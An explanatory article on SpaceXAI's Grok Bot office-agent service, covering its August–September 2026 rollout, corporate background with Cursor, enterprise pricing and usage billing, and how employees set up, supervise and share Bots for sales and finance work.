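# Grok Bot for Enterprise: the September 2026 rollout and its use in sales and finance

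## What is Grok Bot, and who makes it?

Grok Bot is a commercial service in which AI systems do office work on computers that the provider hosts. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, released it as a beta on 11 August 2026 and opened it to large corporate customers on 3 September. A user sends a chat message describing a job, such as updating sales records after a call or pulling receipts out of an inbox, and the software does it in the applications the company already uses for that work. SpaceXAI pitched the service to sales, finance, recruiting, marketing and engineering departments.

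Grok Bot is named after Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company xAI. Cursor, which makes programming tools, provided the accounts, installers and sales desk. SpaceX was still buying Cursor when Grok Bot appeared.

### Agents, connectors and computer use

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions in software, whereas a chatbot takes a question and returns text. The model receives the goal and the current state of the work, picks an action, gets the result and picks the next action, until the job is done or a person has to decide something. eWeek, in *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026), described Grok Bot as part of a general shift from systems that only generate answers to systems that plan and use tools.

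After a sales call, a chatbot can use the transcript to write a summary and a follow-up email. The salesperson then pastes the summary into the CRM (customer relationship management software, such as Salesforce, where a sales team records accounts and deals) and the email into a mail program. An agent opens the customer's record, enters the notes and drafts the follow-up itself. SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), lists this among the jobs that the company's own staff had handed over to Grok Bot, along with setting up new hires and processing invoices that arrived in Gmail.

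All of this depends on access to other companies' software. An agent can get that access through a connector, a link that lets it use an application such as Gmail or Salesforce without going through the screen. The agent sends a request, such as one for every message from a particular supplier, and receives the data. Some connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to outside tools, so developers don't have to build a separate link for each pairing of AI system and application. An agent can also operate software through its screen, which is called computer use. The model receives an image of the screen, chooses where to click or what to type, and then receives a new image showing the result.

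Grok Bot works through connectors and MCP where they are available and falls back on computer use everywhere else, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot*, a launch post on the company's user forum. That order makes sense because a connector delivers clean data and keeps working when a web page is redesigned. But plenty of supplier portals and old accounting packages have no connector. Grok Bot can reach those through computer use, though this takes more steps and creates more chances to click the wrong thing.

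It also reaches further than some buyers may expect, because a signed-in browser lets the agent do whatever the employee could do there, not just the fixed list of operations a connector offers. eWeek considered this delegated authority the important change for IT departments, since an agent with a login may inherit access to customer records and email beyond what its task requires.

Grok Bot works on a cloud computer, a virtual machine with a browser, files and a command line. (A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software on a larger one in a data centre.) The cloud computer keeps files and logins between jobs, and it keeps running after the user shuts their laptop. A Bot is an agent that a user creates inside Grok Bot for a particular job, so the same person might have one Bot for the inbox and another for expenses.

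SpaceXAI has been inconsistent about whether each Bot has its own computer. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026), the September announcement, says that each Bot runs on its own computer in the cloud. Cursor's launch post says that all of a user's Bots share one computer, though each has its own screen, and that users should treat any login or file on it as available to all their Bots. *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*, a note from the analyst firm Constellation Research, also says that isolation is per user. Cursor's account is probably right, at least for the beta, because it is more specific and includes a warning that a vendor would have no reason to invent.

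In software purchasing, a seat is a paid licence for one named user. Companies commonly buy office software by the seat, so the September offer was notable for letting customers invite staff who didn't have one.

### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

At the start of 2026, Musk's AI business was xAI, a company separate from SpaceX. Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, reported on 3 February that Musk was merging the two. On 6 July, the business announced on X, the social network it also owns, that it was now called SpaceXAI. In August, the copyright line on its website still named X.AI LLC.

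Cursor, whose legal name is Anysphere, launched an AI assistant in 2023 that helps programmers write and debug code, and the company grew very quickly. According to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a press release from Cursor's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, the two companies signed an agreement in April 2026 that gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor outright and set up a partnership to speed up the training of AI models. SpaceX announced on 16 June that it was exercising the option.

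The price was $60 billion, all in SpaceX shares. SpaceX had gone public four days earlier, and Fortune (2026) calculated that the price was less than a tenth of what the company had gained in market value since then. The deal looked like less of a bargain by the time it closed. TNW's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that the shares were then at about $136, compared with $135 at the June opening and $192 just before the announcement.

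SpaceX completed its acquisition of Cursor on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Cursor also announced that the process begun in April was complete. Some reports get the order of events wrong. In July, for example, Axios's *Scoop* wrote as if SpaceX had already acquired Cursor, when it had only agreed to.

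Grok Bot went on sale three days before its two makers legally became one company. They had already been working together for months, and in July had released Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI trained alongside Cursor. Constellation Research said Grok Bot appeared to be the first product of the combination, which is fair if "product" means an application rather than the model underneath it. It is unclear which model ran the Bots at launch, as the analysts found no disclosure of it.

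SpaceXAI and Cursor each had something the other lacked. SpaceXAI had models and an enormous stock of computing hardware, but it had been through job cuts and restructurings and had, as Advisor Perspectives put it, limited business adoption. Cursor had the customers, and its coding tools were already running inside much of the Fortune 500, according to TNW's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work*.

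This explains why an office assistant with Grok's name on it used accounts at Cursor, a programming company. Constellation Research noted that Grok Bot used Cursor's sign-in, including single sign-on, which lets employees enter outside software with their company login. It also used Cursor's privacy modes. The download buttons in SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) fetched the installer from a Cursor server, and the link for contacting sales led to Cursor's website. A company whose programmers already used Cursor presumably had a contract, a login system and an administrator in place. Grok Bot could reuse them, so SpaceXAI did not have to build a corporate sales operation almost from scratch.

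On 4 October, Musk agreed to another name change, from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, in reply to a user on X. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) links this to President Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Musk gave no timetable, but later company pages carry the new name.

Then on 30 November the company retired the Cursor brand in favour of Grok Build, a confusing choice because Grok Build was already the name of SpaceXAI's own coding tool, which programmers ran from the command line. Faisal (2026), in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*, explains that the Cursor desktop application became the Grok Build desktop application, with the older tool as its companion. The companion now runs on Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model context and executes its actions. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially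 Grok-ified*, thinks the harness was what had made Cursor popular, and it survived the renaming. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, considered the rebuilt agent architecture a bigger change than the new name. SpaceXAI and Cursor were the names in use during the August and September rollout.

### From prototype to beta

Grok Bot began as a tool for the company's own staff. The fullest account of the timing is *How we built Grok Bot in a month*, a Lenny's Newsletter interview with Roman Ugarte, who helped start and build the product. A small, isolated team had a working internal version four weeks after writing the first line of code, and launched it to the public three weeks later. That puts the first code at around 23 June, seven weeks before the 11 August launch and a week after SpaceX exercised its option on Cursor.

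Ugarte came from the Cursor side, where he led growth while the company went from 15 people to more than 1,000. In July, TNW had reported that Cursor was building a general-purpose office agent, codenamed Sand, to compete with Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work. TNW's launch coverage placed Grok Bot in the same market but did not identify it as Sand. Given the dates and Ugarte's background, Grok Bot very likely began at Cursor under that codename.

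SpaceXAI says the prototype "took off across the company", with teams creating Bots for sales outreach, marketing campaigns, office operations and bug fixes. In SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for GTM* (GTM stands for "go-to-market", the business term for selling and the work around it), a member of the sales staff also recalls rapid adoption during internal testing. The employee wrote a guide for colleagues, which later became the public page. Both accounts come from employees describing their employer's product, and neither says how many people used it or how often. It is plausible that the staff took to it, but employees who work alongside the people who built a tool are also about the easiest to win over.

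The beta of 11 August was limited to three subscriptions: SuperGrok Heavy, a plan for users of the Grok chatbot, and two Cursor plans, Ultra for individuals and Teams Premium for groups. Access cost at least $120 a month, according to Constellation Research. Users could reach their Bots from a desktop computer or an iPhone. SpaceXAI had also given some people early access, and Constellation's analysts said their reviews on X were unsurprisingly glowing.

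Ten days later SpaceXAI widened the beta to SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the Standard version of Cursor Teams. The nine sample jobs it published at the same time suggest that it was aiming mainly at individuals and small firms. One Bot researched sales prospects and drafted messages for the user to approve before sending. Others built a website, made art for a game, chased refunds or took notes in meetings. An "office manager" Bot booked jobs for a shop owner across half a dozen applications. None of the samples covered accounting or corporate purchasing.

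Enterprises could join a waitlist, which SpaceXAI explained only by saying that it was ramping up access for larger rollouts. Details about enterprise controls were also missing, and the day after the launch eWeek called these controls the biggest unanswered question. SpaceXAI already sold such controls with its business chatbot, including audit features and role-based permissions, but the launch materials did not specify which of them applied to Grok Bot. eWeek also found no documentation specific to Bots on how the service stored credentials, what it logged, or how a company could recover from a wrong action. That criticism may have been slightly harsh, since Cursor did refer users to a page on approvals, security and privacy in its launch post.

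Buyers had a recent reason to ask who makes Grok Bot. A researcher had found that Grok Build, then a command-line tool, was uploading programmers' entire code repositories to cloud storage, and SpaceXAI then changed the behaviour. TNW reported that the uploads included passwords and keys saved in the code. It described the tool as Cursor's, but Axios had listed Grok Build and Cursor as separate products in July, and eWeek attributed the fix to SpaceXAI.

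SpaceXAI opened Grok Bot to enterprises on 3 September, after a 23-day waitlist. In its announcement, the company said that enterprises needed to be able to govern Bots at scale, and that the release added access, network and audit controls to let them do so.

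## What did enterprises get in September 2026, and what did they pay afterwards?

On 3 September, SpaceXAI offered Grok Bot free for two weeks, until about 17 September, to companies with a Grok Enterprise or Cursor Enterprise contract. These companies could invite everyone in their organisation, including people without a seat. SpaceXAI mentioned no limit on how many people could join or how much work they could give their Bots.

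Large companies negotiate enterprise contracts with a vendor's sales staff. Cursor also sells a simpler plan, Teams, which smaller groups buy online by the seat. According to Cursor's *Enterprise billing*, Enterprise customers get everything in Teams plus pooled usage, payment by invoice and finer administrative controls. The September offer did not include Teams customers, but their subscriptions already covered Grok Bot.

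According to SpaceXAI's wording, the two weeks began with the announcement, no matter when a company switched Grok Bot on. A company whose security staff spent ten days reviewing the product would have had about four days left to try it. That is a short time to judge software meant for recurring work. Even in the full two weeks, a monthly finance job might run once or not at all.

SpaceXAI's announcement gave examples of tasks in sales, recruiting, marketing, finance and engineering, with no more attention to sales and finance than to the other three. Recruiting Bots shortlisted candidates overnight and filed interview scorecards. Marketing Bots passed webinar questions to the salespeople whose customers had attended, and engineering Bots checked proposed code changes for bugs and security problems. SpaceXAI said the heaviest use was outside engineering. If so, many of the most likely users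 at a Cursor customer had never needed a Cursor seat.

### Inviting people without a seat

A company's Cursor seats mostly belonged to its programmers, and someone in accounts payable had no reason to hold one. During the free fortnight, the company could invite that person to find out whether a Bot could help with invoices. Normally it would have had to pay for their access first.

SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, an administrator guide updated in November, explains how to invite colleagues. An administrator clicks "Invite Team" on the Grok Bot page of Cursor's dashboard, the website where customers manage their accounts. Colleagues who already use Cursor receive an email with a download link. Others are invited to join their employer's Cursor team, so accounts payable staff, for example, join an account that the employer probably opened for its programmers.

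At companies that use SCIM, a standard that lets a company's staff directory create and remove accounts in outside software automatically, administrators can use the invitation button only for existing Cursor users. They have to add everyone else through the directory first. Cursor offers SCIM only on its Enterprise plan, so this restriction affects the kind of customer the September offer was for. Cursor may have added the button after the offer, since it did not mention the button in the guide it had online on 2 September.

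### From eligibility to first use

That earlier guide, Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, told Enterprise customers to start by contacting their account team, the vendor's staff assigned to them. The administrator then had to check the company's privacy setting. An older setting, Privacy Mode (Legacy), blocked Grok Bot, so a company using it had to switch to another setting first.

Next, the administrator opened the Grok Bot page in the dashboard. A set-up wizard covered privacy, pricing and the available AI models, and the administrator could then switch the product on. Employees installed the app, signed in with a Cursor account and logged their Bots in to the other applications their job required. SpaceXAI released Android and iPad versions in the same week as the enterprise offer, so employees could do this from more devices than in August. Employees whose company had not yet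 given them access could request it in the app.

On 2 September, the switch applied to the whole organisation, so a company could not use it to open Grok Bot only to the finance department. SpaceXAI announced new access controls the next day but did not describe them, so the offer may have included a way to limit access by group.

By October at the latest, an Enterprise administrator could turn on Grok Bot without contacting anyone, according to Cursor's revised guide, and open it to all members or only to chosen groups. Set-up now included accepting separate Grok Bot terms. The set-up screen also offered to turn on Cloud Agents if the company had turned them off. Cloud Agents is Cursor's service for running coding jobs on separate computers, so a finance team would have little use for it.

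These changes made the product much easier to try, but the company did not update all its instructions. In November, Cursor's help page *Plans and billing* still directed Cursor Enterprise customers to their account executive and Grok Enterprise customers to an account manager. Companies with only a Grok contract probably did need to go through an account manager, since the self-service steps all use Cursor's dashboard.

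### When the free period ended

SpaceXAI did not explain in its announcement what would happen to invited people after the two weeks, and it does not appear to have extended the offer. Cursor says the free trial for individuals is a usage credit that lasts up to seven days and never turns into a paid plan. Enterprises had no such public assurance, although their administrators may have seen the terms in the wizard, which covered pricing.

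Invited people most likely moved onto the company's existing contract. They had presumably joined its Cursor team, and an Enterprise contract pools usage across all team members. Their work after 17 September would have drawn on that pool unless the company removed them or switched Grok Bot off. The terms the company had negotiated would have determined whether each of them also needed a paid seat.

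Cursor lets many individual customers link a SuperGrok subscription to get Grok Bot usage, but not on Enterprise seats, so people on those seats could not pay for their own use this way. A company that decided to stop after the trial could switch Grok Bot off for everyone. This would make it easy to resume later, because it did not delete the cloud computers, but it also left files and logins on them after the trial ended.

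By November, companies had another way to give people without seats access to Grok Bot. Team Bots, which several colleagues share, had launched on 28 September, and companies could add them to Slack, the workplace messaging service. SpaceXAI added a setting that lets people in the company's Slack workspace use certain Team Bots without belonging to the Cursor team or linking an account. The setting is on by default and these people's usage counts towards the team's, so administrators who expect only invited members to run up costs may want to check it.

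### What the plans cost

The price of Grok Bot on an enterprise contract is not public. Cursor quotes Enterprise prices only through its sales staff, so the list prices of other plans are the nearest guide.

The August beta included three plans: Cursor Teams Premium at $120 per seat a month, Cursor Ultra at $200 a month and SuperGrok Heavy at $300 a month. Hall's *SpaceXAI expands Grok Bot to iPad as access expands to cheaper plans* says Grok Bot initially required a $300 subscription, but that was true only for people who came to it through Grok.

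Prices fell quickly. The wider beta of 21 August cut the entry price for a group by two-thirds, to $40 for a Cursor Teams Standard seat. Hall reported that by early September Grok Bot also worked with Cursor Pro, at $20 a month. By the time enterprises got their free fortnight, an individual could therefore use Grok Bot cheaply, though with a smaller allowance than on the expensive plans.

On 12 October, SpaceXAI combined Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid version of X in one set of plans (*Introducing The X Subscription*, 2026). Grok Bot comes with the Premium ($30 a month), Super ($100) and Ultra ($200) plans, but not with Plus ($8). Teams pay the same prices per seat. Existing subscribers could keep their old plans and prices.

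| Grok Bot available from | Plan | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Cursor Teams Premium | $120 per seat |
| 11 August | Cursor Ultra | $200 |
| 11 August | SuperGrok Heavy | $300 |
| 21 August | Cursor Teams Standard | $40 per seat |
| Early September | Cursor Pro | $20 |
| 12 October | X Subscription Premium | $30, also per team seat |
| 12 October | X Subscription Super | $100, also per team seat |
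| 12 October | X Subscription Ultra | $200, also per team seat |

A more expensive seat can be better value. Cursor's *Team Pricing* lists the usage allowance of a Super seat as 3.75 times that of a Premium seat, and that of an Ultra seat as 12.5 times. If the employee uses the full allowance, usage that costs $30 on Premium costs about $27 on Super and about $16 on Ultra. Teams can mix the three and can also hand out free seats, which carry no allowance from the team.

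SpaceXAI let people keep their old plans, so the new ones added to the range instead of replacing it. In November, Cursor's help page had separate instructions for 15 situations, depending on which subscription a person held and who had sold it. Parvez (2026), in *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*, called the plans a "jumble", which seems fair.

Suppose a company wants Grok Bot for 200 staff. At $120 per Teams Premium seat, it would pay $24,000 a month. The same staff would cost $8,000 on the old Standard seats and $6,000 on the X Subscription's Premium seats. If 20 of them used their Bots heavily and needed Ultra seats, the X Subscription total would be $9,400. A real enterprise customer would negotiate its own price, which might be quite different. None of these figures includes usage beyond the allowance.

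### Paying for usage

The seat price is only part of the cost because Bots use computing power as they work. Most plans include a weekly allowance. Constellation Research reported at launch that customers who exceeded it would pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Messages are a poor guide to the bill because even a short one can start a job that takes hundreds of steps. For this reason, Cursor measures the individual trial in steps and tokens.

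On the older Cursor plans, work beyond the allowance continues as "on-demand usage" if the customer has enabled it, and on Teams it is enabled by default. One user complained about this on Cursor's forum, in a thread titled *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*. Cursor replied that the product was working as intended and recommended setting the on-demand limit to $0 to prevent extra charges. It also confirmed that the dashboard meter did not break down spending by product. However, its guides for administrators describe a usage page that does, so the availability of this breakdown may depend on the account type or the date.

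Even a monthly limit does not stop spending immediately. If a Bot is already working when the customer reaches the limit, Cursor lets it finish its run before blocking further on-demand usage. The excess would be trivial for a quick question but could be larger for a Bot halfway through several hundred invoices, though stopping there might cause worse problems than a slightly higher bill.

The X Subscription makes surprise bills less likely for teams because they pay for additional usage from a prepaid balance, whereas Cursor bills older Teams plans afterwards. An administrator can also set a monthly limit for the team and another for each member. But the weekly allowance now covers Grok Bot, Cursor and the Grok apps together, so an employee who uses a Bot heavily has less left for Cursor and the apps.

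Enterprise customers have a similar problem on a larger scale, since all their members share one pool. In October, SpaceXAI extended that pool to cover both Grok and Cursor. A sales department whose Bots research prospects every night could use up capacity that the company bought for its programmers.

The customer also has little control over the price of each job. In its September guide, Cursor said that it chose the models behind Grok Bot, that the mix could change, and that customers would pay the rate for whichever model handled a request. Administrators could list permitted models, but had to acknowledge during set-up that Grok Bot might not follow the list. The choice of model could affect costs considerably, because prices on Cursor's list for teams range from $0.50 to $40 per million output tokens. Cursor has not disclosed which of those models the Bots use or how often.

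Neither the September guide nor the November one mentions a separate spending cap for Grok Bot. The controls on on-demand spending apply to the whole account, so if an administrator lowers the limit because the sales team's Bots are getting expensive, the lower limit also applies to the programmers' coding tools. Restricting Grok Bot to certain groups is more precise, but it only controls how many people can spend money on it, not how much each person spends.

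## How does an employee hand a multi-step job to a Bot?

An employee creates a Bot for one kind of job, gives it access to the applications the job involves, and sends it a message describing the task and its limits. The Bot works on its cloud computer until it finishes or needs a person to make a decision. At launch, SpaceXAI contrasted this with AI tools that may ask users to build a workflow first.

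### Setting up a Bot

In September, the employee clicked "New" in the app and filled in a name, a title and a description. According to Cursor's user guide at the time, *Work with Grok Bot*, narrow roles work better than broad ones. A role like "Expense Manager" gives a Bot some guidance and lets it use what it remembers from one week's expenses the next week, while "General Helper" does neither. Cursor recommended a separate Bot for work with its own goal, tools, working style, approval limits or schedule.

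The description was for rules that should always apply, such as never sending external messages without a person's approval. One-off instructions, such as drafting follow-ups for twelve accounts, went into ordinary messages.

By mid-November, personal Bots no longer had a description. Employees now state the job and its limits in their first message and ask the Bot to remember them, according to SpaceXSI's *Create and manage Bots*. This leaves less to fill in, but it puts lasting rules in the Bot's memory, and Cursor had earlier advised keeping safety boundaries in the description instead. Memory is also harder to inspect, because a personal Bot has no screen listing what it has saved and the employee has to ask it. SpaceXSI now recommends backing up safety limits with approvals and with rules for Auto Review, a separate AI model that checks risky actions.

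Next, the employee gives the Bot access to the applications it needs. If an application has a connector, the employee logs in once through a browser, and all of that employee's Bots can then use it. Otherwise, the Bot opens the website on its cloud computer. At the time of the rollout, when a site required a password or security code, the Bot handed the screen to the employee, who entered it and told the Bot to continue.

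Later, the Bot could handle more of the login itself. According to the newer version of Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*, the Bot first tries a login the employee has saved in Vault, Grok Bot's credential store, then a connected password manager, then a secure form. It still hands the screen to the employee for single sign-on and passkeys, which many large companies use.

### Giving it a task and getting the work back

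A good task message states the result, the sources and the point at which the Bot must stop. In one of Cursor's examples, the employee attaches a signed policy and a spreadsheet of the month's transactions. The employee asks the Bot to check the transactions against the policy, cite the relevant section for every exception, and return a new spreadsheet with a short summary. The message forbids changes to the originals but doesn't list the clicks. SpaceXSI's *Message and collaborate* recommends leading with the result and linking to the authoritative source.

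While the Bot works, its conversation shows which tools it is using and which files it has created. Employees can also watch its screen, but the designers tried not to encourage this. *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) explains their reasoning. SpaceXSI, then still called SpaceXAI, published it on the day of the enterprise offer.

The designers tried showing the cloud computer in a floating window, beside the conversation, in a pop-up and at full screen. The more prominent they made it, the more people supervised the Bot. They settled on an icon that turns purple while the computer is active, a side panel for anyone who wants to follow along, and a full-screen view for taking control. A running description of the Bot's current action caused a similar problem, because people who saw one step wanted to see the rest. The designers concluded that users mostly wanted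 reassurance, so they animated the Bot's avatar, which shows the current action only when the user hovers over it.

Leaving the Bot to work unwatched makes sense for jobs that take hours, since delegation saves little time if the employee watches throughout. But most of the checking then happens at the end, so the result has to be easy to check. Cursor recommends asking for source links, screenshots, timestamps, a short log of actions and a list of anything the Bot couldn't verify. For important work, the Bot should also separate facts from assumptions, and completed actions from those still waiting for approval.

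When a Bot prepares an email, the employee sees a draft that they can edit, send or discard. By November, Bots drafted outgoing messages for review by default, though a Bot's owner could turn this off. Employees can redirect a Bot partway through a job with a new message, or end the job by writing "Stop now", but neither undoes what the Bot has already done.

The Bot and its conversation remain after the job ends. The app's sidebar lists Bots, whereas most AI products list past chats. The designers observed that people rarely reopen chats older than their five most recent. They thought that habit was reasonable for questions but strange for an agent that is supposed to remember earlier work and take responsibility over time.

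On Cursor's user forum, Hertz, in *Grok Bots as always-on workers vs topic threads*, compared Grok Bot with Claude Cowork, where he kept one short chat per issue and used the chats as a record. He found Grok Bot less clear for keeping and retrieving focused information. The reply confirmed that each Bot is meant to have one continuous conversation. Users can search old messages and reply in threads, but a Bot that handled 40 supplier disputes would have all 40 in the same conversation.

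### A worked example: account health

Account health is a supplier's estimate of whether its existing customers are likely to renew, leave or buy more. Judging it means comparing information from several systems, usually every week. One of the sample roles in Cursor's *Grok Bot use cases* hands this comparison to a Bot.

The employee connects four sources: the CRM, product-usage data, the support system and billing. In the sample task, the Bot reviews a portfolio of accounts using recent usage, support escalations (problems customers or staff have raised for urgent attention), renewal dates and the activity of the main people at each customer. The Bot returns a ranked watch list. For each account, it must give the evidence, explain why it matters and suggest a next step. It may not contact customers or edit the CRM.

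Suppose a customer's usage has halved in a month, two escalations are open, and the contract ends in six weeks. The Bot might rank this customer first, link to the usage figures and support tickets, and suggest a call. If the account manager knows that the customer's offices were closed for most of the month, they lose a minute reading a wrong ranking. If the Bot had instead emailed the customer about its declining usage, nobody could have taken the message back.

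A wrong CRM entry would be less embarrassing but might do damage for longer. Colleagues rely on those records, and so does the Bot when it prepares the next list. If the Bot entered a mistaken guess about a customer, it could later treat that guess as evidence. This is a good reason for the ban, though Cursor doesn't give it.

Cursor also recommends putting risk thresholds in the Bot's description so that the weekly results stay consistent. Otherwise the Bot might flag a 20% fall in usage one week and ignore a similar fall the next, and the account manager couldn't tell whether the customer or the Bot's standard had changed.

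The ban applies only to this task. Cursor's suggested description for the role is a little looser, since it forbids contacting a customer or changing an account *without approval*, which leaves room to add approved actions later. The shorter version of the task in SpaceXSI's *Use Cases*, updated in November, still forbids contacting anyone but no longer mentions the CRM, so an employee who copies it should add the CRM ban back.

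### Why start with reading and drafting?

Every sample task in Cursor's collection ends with something for a person to review. Cursor advises employees to limit a new Bot to reading and preparation at first, and to add approved actions or a schedule after they have checked the results.

An employee following this advice runs one real task with a safe scope and corrects the output until it is good enough to review without further help. They then save the process as a skill, a reusable set of instructions for a task, and test it on a second input. They schedule it only after deciding what the Bot should do when something fails. Even then, sending, purchasing, publishing and other consequential actions still require approval.

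Drafts let the employee find missing instructions before they affect customers. For example, if the account-health Bot keeps flagging customers who have already renewed, the employee can correct the rule. The same gap is much harder to discover after the Bot has begun sending renewal reminders.

SpaceXSI (2026) describes a "crawl, walk, run" introduction of Grok Bot in the company's own customer support. At first, the Bot handled support tickets as though they were assigned to it, but it could write only internal notes. A person had to approve every action that changed anything. Staff could therefore check whether it identified the problem correctly and proposed the right response without exposing customers to its mistakes.

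A workflow that succeeds today may fail after a website changes its layout. SpaceXAI's documentation tells users to test again when a website, application or data format changes. This is better advice than the company's August launch post, which quoted a salesperson who had shown Grok Bot a workflow once and now trusted it "to run forever" without verifying or reviewing the work.

### Teaching a Bot by demonstration

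When a job is easier to show than to describe, an employee can teach it to a Bot by demonstration. According to SpaceXSI's *Skills and routines*, the employee opens a one-to-one conversation with the Bot, brings up its computer and chooses "Teach a task". The employee describes the intended result, performs the job once in the browser and stops the recording. The Bot turns the demonstration into a draft skill for the employee to review, correct and test on a safe example.

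A recording can last up to ten minutes and captures visible actions on the computer but not sound, so the Bot misses anything the employee explains aloud. One demonstration also shows only one case. If an employee files an invoice that matches its purchase order, the recording doesn't show what to do when the amounts differ. SpaceXSI therefore tells employees to add decision rules, instructions for failures and approval limits to the draft.

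According to the launch post, the Bot saves the demonstration as a routine, a workflow that it repeats on a schedule or in response to an event. The later, more precise documentation says that the Bot first saves a skill, and the employee then asks for a routine that runs it. This lets the employee correct the method before it starts repeating. The demonstration feature was still reaching users gradually in November. Those who didn't have it could complete a task with the Bot and then ask it to write a skill based on that work.

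To create a routine, the employee tells the Bot in ordinary words what to do and when. In one of the documentation's examples, which continues the account-health job, the Bot checks the current account list at 8:00 a.m. every weekday for customers at risk and posts a watch list with links. It is still not allowed to contact customers. If the data is unavailable, it has to report the failure instead of using old figures, because a list built from last week's data could look normal.

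Routines can also start from an event, such as an email or a Slack message containing a particular phrase. SpaceXSI recommends narrow triggers, because a routine that reacts to every message in a busy channel can use up a week's allowance in a day. It also recommends making retries safe where possible, so that repeating a job doesn't create a duplicate invoice, for example.

The "Test" button starts a run that does real work and can change files or act in connected applications, so the employee needs safe inputs and approval limits in place before pressing it. The app keeps the 20 most recent runs of each routine, which covers four weeks for a job that runs every weekday but less than a day for one that runs every hour.

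### Several Bots on one job

An employee with ten Bots could spend the morning passing messages between them. The designers noticed that some users had solved this by creating a "chief of staff" Bot, which took their directions, passed the work to the specialist Bots, and checked with them when a decision needed human judgment. By November, SpaceXSI had made this a standard feature called the primary Bot.

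The specialist Bots are separate mainly because they need to remember different things. A legal Bot may need the history of a dispute, while a finance Bot may need years of financial records. The designers thought one large shared memory would make it harder to give each Bot the relevant information. They gave each Bot its own memory and routines, but let all of a user's Bots share tools and skills. This separation helps keep each Bot on task but offers little security, because the Bots still share the files and logins on the cloud computer.

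Bots pass work to each other by message. The Bot that receives a message wakes up, does its part and can reply later. The employee can see the exchange. If the work needs several Bots at once, the employee can put two to six of them in a group chat. In Cursor's example, a researcher gathers sources, a writer drafts from them and a reviewer lists only the problems that would block publication. Each stage has one owner because Bots working on the same stage in parallel tend to duplicate work.

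SpaceXSI's finance example is a team of Bots for the month-end close, when accountants finalise the month's books. One Bot matches invoices to purchase orders, another reconciles expenses with receipts, and a third lists the mismatches for a person to sign off.

The designers considered adding dashboards and assignment boards to manage such groups, but decided that these gave users more coordination to do. Their solution is simple, but it leaves some gaps. Approval requests and email drafts do not appear in group chats, so an employee who reads only the group could miss that a Bot is waiting for permission. There is also no switch to stop Bots from messaging each other, so the employee has to tell them to stop, and every reply the Bots send counts towards usage.

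### Sharing a Bot with colleagues

An employee who has built a useful Bot can publish it as a template. A colleague who adds the template gets a copy with the same identity, instructions, skills and routines, but not the owner's computer, logins or conversations. The colleague has to connect their own applications. Before publishing, the owner should remove customer data and internal web addresses from the instructions, because anyone with a public link can read them. By November, Enterprise teams could share templates only internally unless an administrator allowed wider sharing.

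Templates spread a good method quickly, but each colleague ends up with a separate Bot. *Your next sales teammate should be a Grok Bot* (Wang, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's own sales staff started with individual Bots for researching accounts and managing their pipelines. They later moved to shared Bots so that an improvement would reach everybody without each person updating their setup.

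These shared Bots are Team Bots, which arrived too late for the free enterprise fortnight. According to SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), a Team Bot brings together four things:

- context, meaning the files, instructions and skills relevant to its role
- connectors, which each person can set up individually or the team can configure for everyone
- credentials for outside services that have no connector
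- memories of what it has learned

Each person's conversation with a Team Bot is private, even from the Bot's owner and its Managers, the colleagues who can edit it. The Bot keeps separate memories about working with each person. It can also learn things for the whole team, but the owner or a Manager has to approve what it learns from teammates. If a salesperson tells the Bot to write shorter emails, it remembers that preference only for that salesperson. If someone corrects it on the company's discount rules, the Bot could use the correction with the whole team once a Manager approves it.

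In a private chat, the Team Bot usually works on the employee's cloud computer and asks before using their accounts. In a Slack channel or group chat, it uses its own computer, and everyone there can see its replies. Files, connectors and credentials that the owner or a Manager adds are available in every teammate's chat.

Managers can also share their own application logins, but only if an administrator has enabled this. SpaceXSI warns that everyone using the Bot then acts through the Manager's account, including when the Bot makes changes. Salesforce would presumably record the Manager as the author of an edit that a junior colleague requested.

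The best argument for a Team Bot is that an expert can maintain it. *Giving every team a data scientist with Grok Bot* (Xu, 2026) points out that a personal Bot depends on what its owner knows to teach it, whereas the company's Data Bot uses skills that its data scientists maintain for everyone. This would also suit a finance department, where few employees know every accounting rule. But a mistake in a shared skill affects everyone who uses it, so someone has to be responsible for checking the shared skills.

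SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), released on 2 November, announced that employees could now share a Team Bot with selected people or groups and use it in Microsoft Teams. Bots could also identify unfinished work and offer to take it on, so employees no longer always had to ask first.

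## What work did sales teams give to Bots?

Sales teams gave Bots much of the research, drafting and record-keeping around their conversations with customers. SpaceXAI gave two examples in its September announcement. Before any contact, Bots could watch webinars and podcasts by people at target accounts (the companies a salesperson wants to sell to) and leave email and LinkedIn drafts for review in the morning. During a call, a Bot could update the slides from live notes, so the next steps were on screen before the meeting ended.

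Krista Letz, who sells to large companies for SpaceXSI, has described this work in far more detail. Her internal guide became SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for GTM*. *Grok Bot for GTM Teams* (GTMnow, 2026) reported that almost 3 million people had viewed the version she posted on X. Her job suits the product unusually well, because she works for its maker and sells to companies whose executives post on X and appear on podcasts. A Bot would have much less to monitor overnight for a salesperson whose customers are less public, such as dentists.

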